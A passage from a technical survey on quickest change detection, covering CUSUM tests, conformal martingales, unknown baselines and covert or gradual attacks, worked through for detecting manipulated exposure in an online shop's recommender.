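The victim's optimality guarantee covers only tilted attacks. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who knows the stopping rule might cause a larger loss with a different distribution. Their simulations include only a random alternative, which is a weak test. If all distributions over the six combinations are equally likely, the average loss is 0.92 per play, nearly twice the minimum, and an adversary who wants to stay hidden would not choose at random.

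Other work suggests that the gap is small. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) shows that, under certain conditions, one can find the least favourable distribution in a set of possible attacks and run an ordinary CUSUM test designed for it. That test has the smallest worst-case delay over the set and is easier to run than a GLR test.

Liang and Veeravalli (2021), in *Non-Parametric Quickest Detection of a Change in the Mean*, apply this idea to bounded observations whose mean rises by at least a given amount. The least favourable distribution is again the exponentially tilted baseline. They prove that a CUSUM tuned to it minimizes the worst-case delay over all such changes, tilted or not, as γ grows. Like Kazari and colleagues, they assume independent observations and a constant change. They also assume smooth distributions. Their theorem covers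 only increases, but the argument also works for a fall in the victim's payoffs.

Each payoff changes the CUSUM statistic by an amount that depends linearly on the payoff, so the statistic's average rise per play depends only on the average loss. Every attack with an average loss of 0.5 per play raises the statistic by an average of 0.0177 per play, whatever its form. If the adversary doubles the loss to 1 per play, the statistic rises three times as fast, and the total loss before the alarm falls by about a third. To first order, the adversary gains nothing by using an attack outside the tilted family, even if it knows the detection rule.

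At a realistic γ, the adversary can gain a little by having the mediator recommend only the combinations that pay the victim 5 or 6, with 6 coming up 58% of the time. The average loss is still 0.5, but the payoffs hardly vary, so the CUSUM sum rarely returns to zero. Restarts save the victim 56 plays under the tilted attack, and she would lose most of that saving here. Her total loss would be about 280 instead of 250.

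No constant attack that causes a loss of at least ε can delay the alarm much longer than that on average. Each play adds at most 0.341 to the sum, so the sum at the alarm can't exceed μ + 0.341. By Wald's identity, the average delay is at most (μ + 0.341) / 0.0177 plays.

Both payoffs in the 5-or-6 attack are normally rare, and the attack's divergence from the baseline is 2.9 nats per play. A GLR test that allowed any distribution would detect the attack within a handful of plays, but the tilted test does not use much of this evidence and takes more than 500. The victim could run both tests, with a slightly higher threshold for each.

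Liang and Veeravalli also simplify the test for small changes. The victim adds up how far each payoff falls below the midpoint between her normal average and the average she wants to detect, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. In the Game of Chicken, the midpoint is 5.83. She needs the mean of her normal payoffs to compute the sum and their variance to set the threshold. In simulations with beta-distributed numbers, this version performed almost as well as the test that used the full baseline.

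The shop can use a CUSUM in the same way, separating garden tools from everything else and tuning the test to a rise from 10% to 15%. The test gains at least 0.0122 nats per recommendation from any attack that raises the share that far, whichever categories lose exposure. If the operator doesn't know which category an adversary would promote, it can run four such tests, one for each category. With a combined γ of one million, they detect the promotion of garden tools after about 760 recommendations. That is close to the 780 for the list of 12 attacks, but the operator no longer has to guess which categories lose exposure. Promoting kitchenware by five points is harder to detect, because a rise from 40% to 45% provides only 0.0051 nats per recommendation.

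## When the normal distribution is unknown or keeps changing

The tests so far compare recommendations with a baseline that is assumed to be known exactly, but in practice the operator estimates it from old logs. Wang and Xie treat the baseline as known because normal data are usually abundant. This is reasonable for four categories and 100,000 recommendations a day, but much less reasonable for a catalogue of thousands of products or a recommender that retrains every night.

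### What a wrong baseline does

Suppose the operator estimates the share of garden tools at 9% and kitchenware at 41%, when the true shares are 10% and 40%. An error of one percentage point in the share of garden tools is typical of an estimate from about 900 recommendations. With a threshold of 9.5, CUSUM then raises a false alarm about every 50,000 recommendations instead of every million, which means two a day instead of one every ten days.

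If q̂ is the estimated baseline, the average change in the CUSUM sum without an attack is

D(q0 from q̂) − D(q0 from q1)

The first term is the estimation error, and the second is D0, the usual rate of fall. A small error slows the fall, which shortens γ considerably. If the error exceeds D0, the sum rises even without an attack and soon causes a false alarm, which a higher threshold only delays.

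When the normal distribution over K categories is estimated from n clean recommendations, the average error, measured as divergence, is about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. For small errors, the divergence is approximately half the sum of (q̂ − q0)²/q0 over the categories, where q̂ is a category's estimated share and q0 is its true share. Since q̂ has variance q0(1 − q0)/n, each category contributes (1 − q0)/(2n) on average. The true shares sum to 1, so these contributions add up to (K − 1)/(2n).

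| Categories or products | Clean recommendations | Average error in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 900 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 0.000015 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 390,000 | 0.0013 |

The error in the third row is nearly twice the D0 of 0.0129 in the four-category example. The sum would rise by about 0.012 per recommendation and reach the threshold in fewer than 1,000 recommendations. Cutting the error to a tenth of D0 takes about 390,000 clean recommendations, or four days of logs. The formula also assumes that every product has appeared several times. A product that has never appeared has an estimated share of zero, so its first recommendation would be treated as infinitely surprising unless the operator reserves a small probability for unseen products.

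### Why testing for one change is safer

An error of 0.025 nats in the estimated baseline has its full effect on a test that looks for any difference from that baseline, product by product. It has much less effect on a test for one particular change. Suppose the operator defines the attack as multiplying the estimated share of every garden tool by 1.5 and that of every kitchen product by 0.875. The likelihood ratio for a spade is then 1.5 even if its estimated share is wrong, so errors in the estimated shares within a category cancel out of the ratio.

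Errors in the category shares remain. With 20,000 clean recommendations, they typically shift the average step up or down by about 0.001 nats, whether there are four products or 1,000. That is about a tenth of D0, but an upward shift of that size roughly halves γ.

### Guarding against a whole set of baselines

An operator who knows only an upper limit on the normal share of garden tools can still use the e-detectors of Shin and colleagues, described earlier, but will detect manipulation more slowly.

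Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, showed that for any set of possible baselines, if a test has a mean time to false alarm of at least γ under every baseline in the set, its detection delay is at least about ln γ divided by the divergence of the attack from the nearest baseline. The result holds for independent observations as γ grows, under Pollak's criterion. They also constructed a test that achieves this delay when the observations are bounded and the set contains every distribution whose mean is below some limit. The shop fits this case if the operator records a garden tool as 1 and anything else as 0.

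The table shows what the ceiling costs when an attack raises the share to 15% and γ is one million:

| Highest share the operator accepts as normal | Divergence from the nearest baseline | First-order delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0122 | 1,130 |
| 11% | 0.0074 | 1,860 |
| 13% | 0.0017 | 8,100 |
| 15% | 0 | no detection |

A single set of normal distributions for the whole year is a poor choice. If garden tools reach 20% of recommendations every spring, an attack that raises them to 15% in winter can still produce a distribution inside the set. The operator needs a separate, narrower set for each season.

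### Comparing recent data with older data

The operator can also look for a point in the log where the shares change, without using a separate baseline. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) describes two older methods of this kind, a "self-starting" CUSUM and repeated generalized likelihood ratio tests for normally distributed data.

Huang and Veeravalli analyze a test that compares the averages before and after every possible split of the log. They assume that no attack begins during the first m observations, where m is at least 8σ²β/Δ². Here Δ is the change in the average, σ² is a bound on how widely the observations vary, and β is the alarm threshold.

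For the shop, σ² is 1/4 and Δ is 0.05. Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% over 30 days makes β about 94, so the operator needs about 76,000 clean recommendations. With twice that number, the guaranteed latency is about 151,000 recommendations, or a day and a half. CUSUM with known distributions had an average delay of about 890 recommendations under the same limit. This comparison understates the scanning test's speed, because the guarantee uses cautious constants and the test will usually detect a change sooner. The theorem's main result is that the latency grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, even though neither distribution is known.

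### Why early attacks are hard to detect

If an attack starts soon after monitoring begins, the operator has little normal data for comparison, and waiting doesn't produce more. Suppose the log contains m normal recommendations followed by k attacked ones. The evidence for a change at the right split is about

k × D(q1 from pool) + m × D(q0 from pool)

where "pool" stands for the shares in the whole log. As the attack continues, the pool comes to resemble q1. The first term then shrinks towards zero, and the second approaches m × D0. The total can never exceed m × D0, however long the operator waits.

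If an alarm requires 12 nats, the five-point attack on the shop takes roughly this long to detect:

| Normal recommendations before the attack | Attacked recommendations needed |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 860 |
| 10,000 | 940 |
| 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 13,000 |
| 900 | the average evidence never reaches 12 nats |

No choice of test statistic removes this limit. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) consider tests that have n clean observations and limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the clean distribution is. Unlimited attacked data would reveal the attacked distribution, q1, exactly, but would add no information about the clean distribution, q0. The test therefore can't do better than someone who knows both distributions and has to decide which one produced the n clean observations, using only those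 observations. For the shop, with a 5% false-alarm limit, a normal approximation gives a maximum chance of ever detecting the attack of about 50% with 100 clean recommendations and 75% with 200.

### Betting on ranks

Conformal martingales need no baseline. Each recommendation gets a score, such as its surprise under a frozen model, and the operator ranks the score among all those so far, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank whatever the baseline, so a bet on unusually high or low ranks is fair. But an ordinary daily cycle also violates exchangeability, so the score has to allow for the time of day.

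The usual conformal martingale methods can be slow to detect an attack. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that a single running bet can lose so much money before the attack that the detection delay grows in proportion to the length of the normal period. The standard CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions can have delays that grow with the square root of γ instead of its logarithm. If γ rises from 10,000 to one million, its square root grows tenfold, but its logarithm grows only by half.

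Their remedy is to start a new bet at every step and learn the scores from the data. The delay then approaches ln γ / D1, the same to first order as when both distributions are known. For a test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the delay approaches ln T / D1, where T is the length of the normal period. Both results assume independent observations and a normal period that grows without limit, so they don't guarantee these delays for early attacks. In a simulation with Gaussian data, restarting the bets cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350.

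Another weakness is that attacked recommendations join the pool against which the operator ranks later ones, so the attack gradually starts to look normal. A fixed reference sample avoids this, but if it happens to contain too few garden tools, every later rank is biased in the same direction and the bets make money even without an attack.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, deal with this by deducting from every bet an amount large enough to cover the plausible error in the reference sample. They also start new bets at every step, all funded from a single initial dollar. If the reference error stays within the assumed limits, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Their bound on the average detection delay is proportional to 1/Δ² and grows with the logarithm of the attack's starting time. Here Δ is the shift in the average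 rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the average deduction. They also prove that no test with this kind of false-alarm guarantee can avoid the logarithmic growth.

If garden tools occupy the top tenth of the shop's ranks, the five-point attack raises the average rank from 0.5 to 0.525. With the standard 95% limit on the reference error, the charge is smaller than this 0.025 increase only if the reference contains more than about 2,950 recommendations. With fewer, the bets can't reliably make money from this attack.

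Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated numbers and on corrupted photographs. In one simulation, the average rose by one standard deviation after 4,000 normal observations. The method detected 90% of these changes within 72 observations, compared with 245 for an earlier method by Shaer and colleagues. The theoretical bound on the delay in this case is about 16,000 observations if the reference limit holds with 95% probability. The bound is therefore useful for seeing how the delay grows, but too loose to predict how long it will be.

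Kuang and Xia use the exact probability of each rank instead of a charge. The n reference scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps. Without an attack, the next score falls into a given gap with probability (1 + N)/(n + t), where t is the number of the current observation and N is the number of earlier monitored scores in that gap. With nine reference scores, each of the ten gaps starts with probability 1/10. If the first monitored score lands in the third gap, that gap's probability rises to 2/11 and each of the others falls to 1/11. Bets based on these probabilities are fair for any baseline and any number of reference scores.

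This makes a large difference when the reference is small. With 30 clean images, the method needed 23 corrupted images for an 80% chance of detection, while Shaer and colleagues' method needed 3,757. However, the probabilities also adapt to the monitored scores, so the evidence weakens. Once the operator has monitored as many recommendations as the reference contains, the average payoff from an attack has halved.

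The false-alarm guarantee is also an average over possible reference samples, so an unlucky sample can produce more false alarms than α suggests. Kuang and Xia prove that this is unavoidable. A test that kept the false-alarm rate within α for every baseline and every reference sample would raise the alarm no more often during an attack than without one. None of these three papers tests its method on recommender data.

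### Learned density ratios

A neural network can estimate the likelihood ratio from two stretches of data without first estimating either distribution. *Adversarial Density Ratio Estimation for Change Point Detection* (Shreyas S, Comar and Kaveri, 2023) describes such a method, developed at Amazon. The network compares a window of 25 observations with the next 10. During training, a second network generates slightly altered windows so that the first learns to recognize small changes.

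They tested it on five public datasets, including web traffic and Bitcoin prices. Their best version found 36% to 81% of the changes that human annotators marked, depending on the dataset. They mention recommenders as an application but don't test one. They also chose the alarm threshold using data with marked changes, and a shop that has never seen an attack wouldn't have such data. They give no bound on false alarms.

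A window of ten recommendations from the shop contains on average only 0.14 nats of evidence about the five-point attack, too little for any network to detect it reliably. The operator would need windows of around 1,000 recommendations, or a sequential test that accumulates the network's output across windows.

### Retraining, new products and seasons

A better estimate of the old baseline doesn't help when the recommender changes for legitimate reasons, because the operator needs to know what it should be showing now. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) notes that conformal martingales in general don't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

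The simplest approach is to collect a new baseline after every release. With four categories, a usable estimate takes 20,000 recommendations, or about five hours. With 1,000 products it takes about four days, so a shop that retrains every night would never finish. The operator also has no protection while collecting the data. An attack through fake ratings takes effect at a release, so it can become part of the new baseline. The operator should therefore compare the new shares with the old ones and look for an explanation of any differences before accepting the new baseline.

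Seasonal changes have no exact start date, but data from the same weeks of the previous year can help set a baseline if the catalogue is similar. New products have no history, so the operator can group them together and estimate the group's share of recommendations from earlier launches. Updating the baseline continuously is more convenient, but the effects of a slow attack can become part of the baseline and go undetected.

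A randomized control group removes the need for a baseline. Suppose the shop serves a random 10% of page loads from a protected system. A new season affects both groups equally. Without an attack, each garden tool has a 10% chance of coming from the control group, however many garden tools the shop is showing that day. The operator can therefore bet on the group instead of the category:

| Recommendation | Multiplier if it came from the live group | Multiplier if it came from the control group |
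|---|---|---|
| Garden tool | 1.034 | 0.690 |
| Kitchenware | 0.986 | 1.127 |
| Books or toys | 1 | 1 |

In each row, 90% of the first multiplier plus 10% of the second equals 1, so the bet is fair for any baseline. The operator must draw the group again for every page load or count each visitor only once. Otherwise, a visitor's first page reveals the group for all later ones.

The control group makes detection slower. The five-point attack produces only 0.0012 nats per recommendation, compared with 0.0141 when the operator knows the baseline. A CUSUM with a γ of one million then takes about 5,000 recommendations, or 75 minutes, to detect the attack. Putting half of all page loads in the control group cuts this to about 2,100 recommendations.

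It is harder to keep the control group both protected from manipulation and comparable to the other group. If the same poisoned model serves both groups, their recommendations shift together and the test detects no difference. If the control group uses an older model, ordinary retraining makes the groups differ even without manipulation. A compromise is to retrain both models on the same schedule but leave ratings from new accounts out of the control model's training data. Leaving out these ratings also causes small differences when there is no manipulation, so the bets must include a margin for them.

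The operator can also keep a trusted copy of the model, feed it the same inputs as the live one and compare the results. If the recommender is deterministic, the two should disagree only for technical reasons, such as a product selling out between the two runs. Suppose this happens in 0.1% of cases. An adversary who moves five percentage points of exposure has to change at least 5% of recommendations. Comparing the two models then provides about 0.15 nats of evidence per recommendation, and a CUSUM with a γ of one million detects the attack in fewer than 100 recommendations. To save computing time, the operator could replay one recommendation in ten and still detect the attack within about 1,000.

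If the recommender chooses at random, the operator can instead use the copy's exact probabilities for each context in the scores described earlier. New products and seasons cause no estimation error because the copy receives the same catalogue and users. But the copy also receives any manipulated inputs, and if it was trained on poisoned data, its output will agree with the live model's.

| | New baseline after each release | Control group | Trusted copy |
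|---|---|---|---|
| A new season | can cause false alarms | no effect | no effect |
| Honest retraining | no protection while collecting data | no effect if both models retrain alike | no effect if the operator updates the copy too |
| Recommendations swapped after the model chose them | detectable | detectable if the control group escapes the swap | detectable if the log shows what users saw |
| Fake ratings in the training data | can become part of the baseline | detectable if the control model did not use them | detectable only if the copy trained without them |
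| Average delay for the five-point attack | 600 | 5,000 | under 100 |

The delays are calculated for the shop, not measured on a real recommender. The three methods work well together. A trusted copy is the fastest protection against swapped recommendations, and a control group with its own training data can reveal poisoning.

### If the reference data were already attacked

If the adversary was promoting garden tools throughout the reference period, the estimated baseline is q1 and the live recommendations match it. The simplest form of Kuang and Xia's argument then applies. A test that keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α for every baseline must do so for an honest shop whose normal share of garden tools is 15%. That shop's data look exactly like the manipulated shop's, so the test will detect the attack with probability at most α, however long it runs. Similarly, in the simulations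 in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, conformal martingales did not grow when a harmful shift was present from the start.

The test is weaker but still works when the reference period includes part of the attack. If the attack covered half of the reference period, the estimated share of garden tools is 12.5%, D1 falls from 0.0141 to 0.0032, and the average delay rises from 600 recommendations to about 2,200.

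The operator can look for this by running the scanning test on the reference log. If the log has 10,000 normal recommendations followed by 10,000 attacked ones, the evidence for a change is about 67 nats, enough to detect it easily. But the scan doesn't show which half is normal, and it can't detect an attack that covered the whole period. To solve these problems, the operator needs an older log, a trusted copy from before the attack, or a control group that the adversary couldn't reach.

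The first sign of a contaminated reference may come when the attack ends. The share of garden tools then falls from 15% to 10%, and a test that looks for changes in both directions raises an alarm just as the shop returns to normal. An operator who finds no cause for such a fall should check whether the reference period was normal before searching for a new attack.

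## Constant attacks too small to detect quickly

In the calculations so far, the adversary chose the size of the attack without considering the detector's settings. An adversary who knows γ, the mean time to false alarm, can do better by choosing a shift so small that the alarm comes barely sooner than a false alarm would.

### Why the ln γ law fails

Suppose the adversary shifts 0.094 percentage points of recommendations from kitchenware to garden tools, raising garden tools from 10% to 10.094%. D1 is then about 0.0000055 nats. With γ at one million, Lorden's formula, ln γ / D1, gives a delay of 2.5 million recommendations.

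The shortest possible delay can't be that long. A rule that ignores the recommendations and has a one-in-a-million chance of raising the alarm at each step has a γ of one million. Its average delay is also one million, whatever the adversary does.

Lorden's law applies when q1 stays fixed as γ grows, but here the adversary picks q1 after learning γ. Ramtin and colleagues analyze this case for CUSUM, letting the attacked distribution approach the baseline as γ grows. They call an adversary covert if even the best test has a detection delay of the same order as γ. They prove theorems about independent observations and do not run experiments on recommenders.

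### Three regimes

The delay depends on the product y = γD0. For small shifts D0 and D1 are almost equal, so y is roughly the evidence, in nats, that the attack would produce over γ recommendations. As γ grows, there are three possibilities:

- If y grows without limit, the delay is about ln y / D1.
- If y settles at a positive constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ, about 0.46 for y = 1 and 0.17 for y = 10.
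- If y shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ itself, and the test is no better than the rule that ignores the data.

The adversary is covert in the last two cases.

All three follow from the more accurate CUSUM formulas given earlier. Setting the mean time to false alarm equal to γ requires a threshold h with e^h − h − 1 = y. Dividing the delay by γ then gives, for small shifts,

delay / γ ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / (e^h − h − 1)

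For y = 1, the threshold h is 1.15 and the ratio is 0.46. When h is close to zero, the numerator and denominator are both about h²/2, so the ratio approaches 1. When y is large, h is about ln y, which gives the first case.

These formulas become exact only if overshoot vanishes. Ramtin and colleagues show that it does if q1/q0 approaches 1 uniformly over all possible observations. This condition fails for their two main examples, normal and exponential distributions, which need a long separate proof. But they note that it holds for observations with finitely many values, so the result applies to categories of recommendations. In the 0.094-point attack, each recommended garden tool adds only 0.009 to the sum, so there is almost no overshoot. A catalogue of products is also finite, but if the adversary doubles the exposure of a very rare product, each appearance adds 0.69, and the formulas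 are less accurate.

The table applies them to the shop with γ set to one million. In every row, exposure moves from kitchenware to garden tools, and the operator has tuned CUSUM to exactly that shift.

| Shift in percentage points | y | Threshold h | Average delay | Recommendations diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,900 | 9.5 | 600 | 30 |
| 1 | 600 | 6.4 | 8,900 | 89 |
| 0.126 | 10 | 2.6 | 168,000 | 213 |
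| 0.094 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 232,000 | 217 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 1.1 | 464,000 | 186 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 800,000 | 80 |

An alarm is also weak evidence of an attack when the shift is small, because the threshold is low. When an alarm sounds at a threshold of 9.5, the recommendations since the last restart are about 13,000 times as probable under the attack as under the baseline. At a threshold of 2.2, they are only about nine times as probable. An operator looking for the 0.094-point shift would get an alarm after an average of 2.3 days during an attack and ten days without one.

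### Total damage

The last column shows what Ramtin and colleagues call total damage, the harm per recommendation multiplied by the delay. The five-point attack diverts 30 recommendations before the alarm. The attack of about 0.1 point is fifty times weaker but lasts almost 400 times as long, so it diverts about 220. Attacks weaker than this do less damage because the delay can't exceed γ.

In the paper, harm per step increases with the divergence D0. If it grows as D0 to the power ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, the largest total damage grows as γ to the power 1 − ρ, and the adversary achieves it by keeping y constant. For the shop, ρ is ½ because halving the shift halves the number of diverted recommendations but cuts the divergence to a quarter. The largest total damage therefore grows as √γ, and is about 0.22 × √γ in the four-category example.

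The square root comes from chance variation in the normal recommendations. In a million of them, the number of garden tools has a standard deviation of 300. For a given rise in garden tools, the attack is hardest to detect if the adversary takes exposure from all the other categories in proportion. The maximum rise is then about 230, or three-quarters of that standard deviation.

The adversary's incentive to keep an attack small depends on the power ρ. If harm grew with the square of the shift, it would be proportional to the divergence, and total damage would be roughly ln y. This rises with the size of the attack, so the adversary would have no reason to keep the attack small. In Kazari and colleagues' game, where harm is proportional to the shift, the minimum loss ε per play rules out covert attacks.

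The square-root law also appears in Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. There the detector watches a Brownian motion, a continuous random path, and the adversary gives it a slight upward drift. The path has no jumps, so there is no overshoot and the CUSUM formulas are exact for every γ. The same three regimes appear, and damage, defined as drift times delay, is largest when the drift shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ. A drift of exactly 1/√γ gives a delay of 0.56γ. For weaker drifts the delay can approach γ slowly. With a drift of γ^−0.75, it is still 18% below γ when γ is 100, and almost 4% below when γ is 100,000. (A remark in the paper puts the limiting threshold for the weakest attacks at 1, but its own formula gives 0.)

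The damage to this shop is small. If customers buy 2% of the garden tools they see, 217 diverted recommendations produce about four sales. A platform with 100 million recommendations a day and the same ten days between false alarms has a γ of one billion, which raises the maximum to about 6,900 diverted recommendations. The damage is 32 times as large on 1,000 times the traffic, so covert attacks divert a smaller share of recommendations on a larger platform.

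### Tuning the test to the wrong size

The figures in the table are optimistic because the operator won't know the size of a real adversary's shift in advance. Suppose the operator uses the CUSUM tuned to five points, with its threshold of 9.5. Its sum rises on average only if the shift exceeds about 2.4 points. Below that, the sum tends to fall even during the attack, and it reaches the threshold only after an unusual run of garden-tool recommendations.

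Using the wrong attack model lengthens the detection delay but does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, which concerns only normal data. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) shows that CUSUM can attain the same false-alarm bounds with the wrong model as with the right one. In a simulated example in *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024), a badly chosen model makes the sum drift down after the change, and the delay becomes very long.

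The next table applies the same approximations to attacks whose size differs from the size the test is tuned to detect, again with γ at one million. These figures are calculations for the shop and do not come from any of the papers.

| Shift the test is tuned to | Average delay for the five-point attack | Most recommendations any constant attack diverts | Shift that achieves this |
|---|---|---|---|
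| 5 points | 600 | about 1,100 | 0.3 points |
| 1 point | 1,150 | about 420 | 0.12 points |
| 0.094 points | 3,700 | 217 | 0.094 points |

An adversary who knows how the five-point test is tuned can divert about five times the number of recommendations in the earlier table. With the test tuned to 0.094 points, a constant shift of any size from kitchenware to garden tools diverts at most 217 recommendations. However, this test needs 3,700 recommendations to detect the five-point attack instead of 600, which takes 53 minutes instead of nine at 100,000 recommendations a day.

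The operator can get most of both benefits by running two tests, one for a five-point shift and one for a very small shift, each with a γ of two million. The combined γ is roughly one million. The five-point attack takes about 650 recommendations to detect, and a constant attack can divert at most about 310.

In practice, detecting a shift of 0.094 points requires an extremely accurate baseline. The operator needs about ten million clean recommendations, or 100 days of logs, to estimate the normal share of garden tools with a standard error of a tenth of that shift. The seasons will change the share by more than that over those 100 days. For many operators, baseline errors will limit detection well before γ does.

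If the operator uses a randomized control group instead of a baseline, the adversary's maximum rises from 217 to about 650 when 10% of page loads are in the control group. It stays at about 217 when half of them are, because the comparison is more precise and the attack reaches only the other half.

### What a stricter false-alarm limit costs

Raising γ from one million to 58 million lowers the chance of a false alarm in 30 days to 5%. For the known five-point attack, this increases the number of diverted recommendations only from 30 to 45. But if the adversary adapts to γ, the maximum number of diverted recommendations grows with the square root of γ, from 217 to about 1,650. The adversary's best shift is then 0.012 points, and the attack lasts 135 days on average.

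Research on industrial security has reached similar conclusions. In discussing attacks that switch on and off, *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) warns that stealthy attacks can be especially effective where strict false-alarm limits force a high threshold. Urbina, Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, propose judging a detector by a curve that plots the greatest impact of an undetected attack against the time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one limits undetected attacks to less damage. A recommender's operator could draw the same curve with diverted recommendations on the vertical axis.

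Accepting more false alarms may not always be the right choice. Total damage is the right measure if an alarm ends the attack for good. But the adversary's best covert attack diverts 94 recommendations per day at a γ of one million and only 12 per day at 58 million, so an operator who cares about the daily rate may be content with the stricter limit.

The operator should therefore state the smallest shift worth detecting, based on the harm a shift would do if it were never detected. A permanent shift of 0.1 point diverts 100 of the shop's recommendations a day, and a shift of one point diverts 1,000. If the operator can tolerate shifts below one point, it can tune CUSUM to detect a one-point shift. Raising γ from one million to 58 million then increases the delay for a one-point attack from 8,900 recommendations to about 15,500, and the number diverted from 89 to 155. The test still gives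 no useful guarantee for the smaller shifts that the operator has chosen to tolerate.

### An adversary who also shapes the normal data

A covert adversary has to keep the attack small because it can't change what the detector saw before the attack. In *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, Budkuley and Choudhari (2026) instead study a sender who designs the data both before and after the change. Their example is a hedge fund that controls the financial data a rating agency sees and wants to delay the discovery that an asset has failed. The paper contains only theory and doesn't discuss recommenders, but a recommender platform that supplies its own exposure figures to an auditor would be in a similar position.

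For each kind of check the receiver might run, the sender first commits to two distributions of signals, one for before the change and one for after. The receiver knows these distributions and the probability of a change at each step. At every step it chooses a check, sees a signal, and decides whether to raise the alarm. Checks may cost money, and the receiver also incurs a fixed penalty for a false alarm and a further penalty for each step of delay.

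Budkuley and Choudhari conclude that the receiver should raise the alarm when the probability that the change has happened crosses a limit that depends on its current beliefs. For the sender, they use a result from the economics of persuasion. A receiver who knows the scheme can't be misled on average, because its possible beliefs after the signals must average to its original belief. But the sender can choose how those beliefs are spread. If the sender's payoff jumps when a belief crosses the receiver's limit, the sender can gain by pushing some beliefs just over that limit and others far below it. The paper gives the sender's best payoff as the concave closure of its payoff function, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the function.

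In the worked example, the change comes at step 0, 1 or 2, with a 20% chance of step 1. The receiver stops at step 1 only if it believes there is at least a 30% chance that the change comes at that step, and the sender earns 1 if the receiver stops there and is right. Without signals, the receiver never stops at step 1, so the sender earns nothing. The sender earns 0.2 on average by sending signals that raise the receiver's belief to 30% two-thirds of the time and lower it to zero otherwise.

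The sender's gain in this example comes from informing the receiver rather than deceiving it, since a sender who simply told the receiver when the change occurs would also earn 0.2. The signals also break the model's rules. At step 1, changes at steps 0 and 1 have both already happened, so the model requires the same distribution of signals for both, but the example uses different ones. With the probabilities that the example's signals imply (70%, 20% and 10%), a scheme that follows the rules can never raise the receiver's belief in a change at step 1 above 22%, and the sender earns nothing. The concave closure is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the sender's gain than as a payoff it can always achieve.

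Budkuley and Choudhari also argue that the receiver's ability to choose its own checks limits the sender. This is plausible if the sender wants to delay the alarm, but not if both sides want the alarm to be correct, because better checks could then help both.

An adversary who controls the reported data can hide large attacks as well as small ones. If the platform reports only category shares, the earlier attack that moves four points of exposure from the spade to the shears has a D1 of zero in the auditor's data, and no choice of γ or threshold will reveal it. The auditor therefore needs at least one source of data that the platform doesn't design.

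## Gradual and intermittent attacks

An attack can build up slowly or stop and start. When a recommender learns continuously from fake ratings, the promoted product's share of recommendations may rise gradually over days. An adversary who pays for fake clicks may buy them only at weekends. The calculations so far assumed that the attacked distribution stays the same from the change point onwards, but an attack that varies can take much longer to detect.

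### Evidence during a ramp

Suppose the adversary moves a small share s of recommendations from kitchenware to garden tools. The divergence is about s²/2 × (1/0.40 + 1/0.10), or 6.25s², so half the shift produces a quarter of the evidence. If the shift grows steadily to its full size over W recommendations, the evidence per recommendation grows with the square of t, the number of recommendations since the start. The total grows with the cube:

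total evidence ≈ D1 × t³ / (3W²)

Here D1 is the divergence of the full attack, 0.0141 nats in the four-category example. If the adversary phases in the five points over 10,000 recommendations, the first 1,000 produce only 0.05 nats, compared with 14 for the sudden attack. The total reaches ln γ, or 13.8 nats for a γ of one million, after about 6,600 recommendations, whereas the sudden attack reaches it after 980. By the time each attack reaches that total, the gradual one has diverted about 110 recommendations and the sudden one about 50.

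The figure of 6,600 is for an operator who knows the shape of the ramp. Like the 980, it uses the cautious threshold of ln γ. With the calibrated threshold of 9.5, the 6,600 falls to roughly 5,800 and the 980 to roughly 600. The threshold matters less for a ramp because the delay depends on the threshold's cube root. Raising γ from one million to 100 million raises the ln γ threshold by a third but the delay by only a tenth.

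A slower ramp takes longer to detect, but the shift is smaller when the alarm sounds. If the five points arrive over 30 days, or three million recommendations, the total reaches 13.8 nats after about three days, when the share of garden tools has risen by half a point. Detecting a gap this small requires an accurate baseline. The operator needs about 360,000 clean recommendations to estimate the normal share with a standard error of a tenth of that gap.

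An ordinary CUSUM tuned to five points makes poor use of the early evidence, because its sum tends to fall until the shift passes 2.4 points, which takes 4,800 recommendations in the faster ramp. With a CUSUM tuned to one point, the sum starts to rise at about half a point, after 1,000 recommendations. Once the ramp passes one point, each later recommendation is at least as likely to raise this sum as under a constant one-point attack, so the remaining delay is at most the 8,900 recommendations calculated earlier for that attack.

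### Attacks that arrive in stages

Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, studied changes that pass through several temporary stages before settling down. Their main example of such a process is a power line failure. The operator knows the distribution in each stage but not how long each stage lasts. For two stages, the best possible delay satisfies approximately

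d × I1 + (delay − d) × I2 = ln γ

where d is the length of the first stage, and I1 and I2 are the divergences of the two stages from the baseline. If the first stage alone produces ln γ nats, the alarm comes during that stage and the second has no effect.

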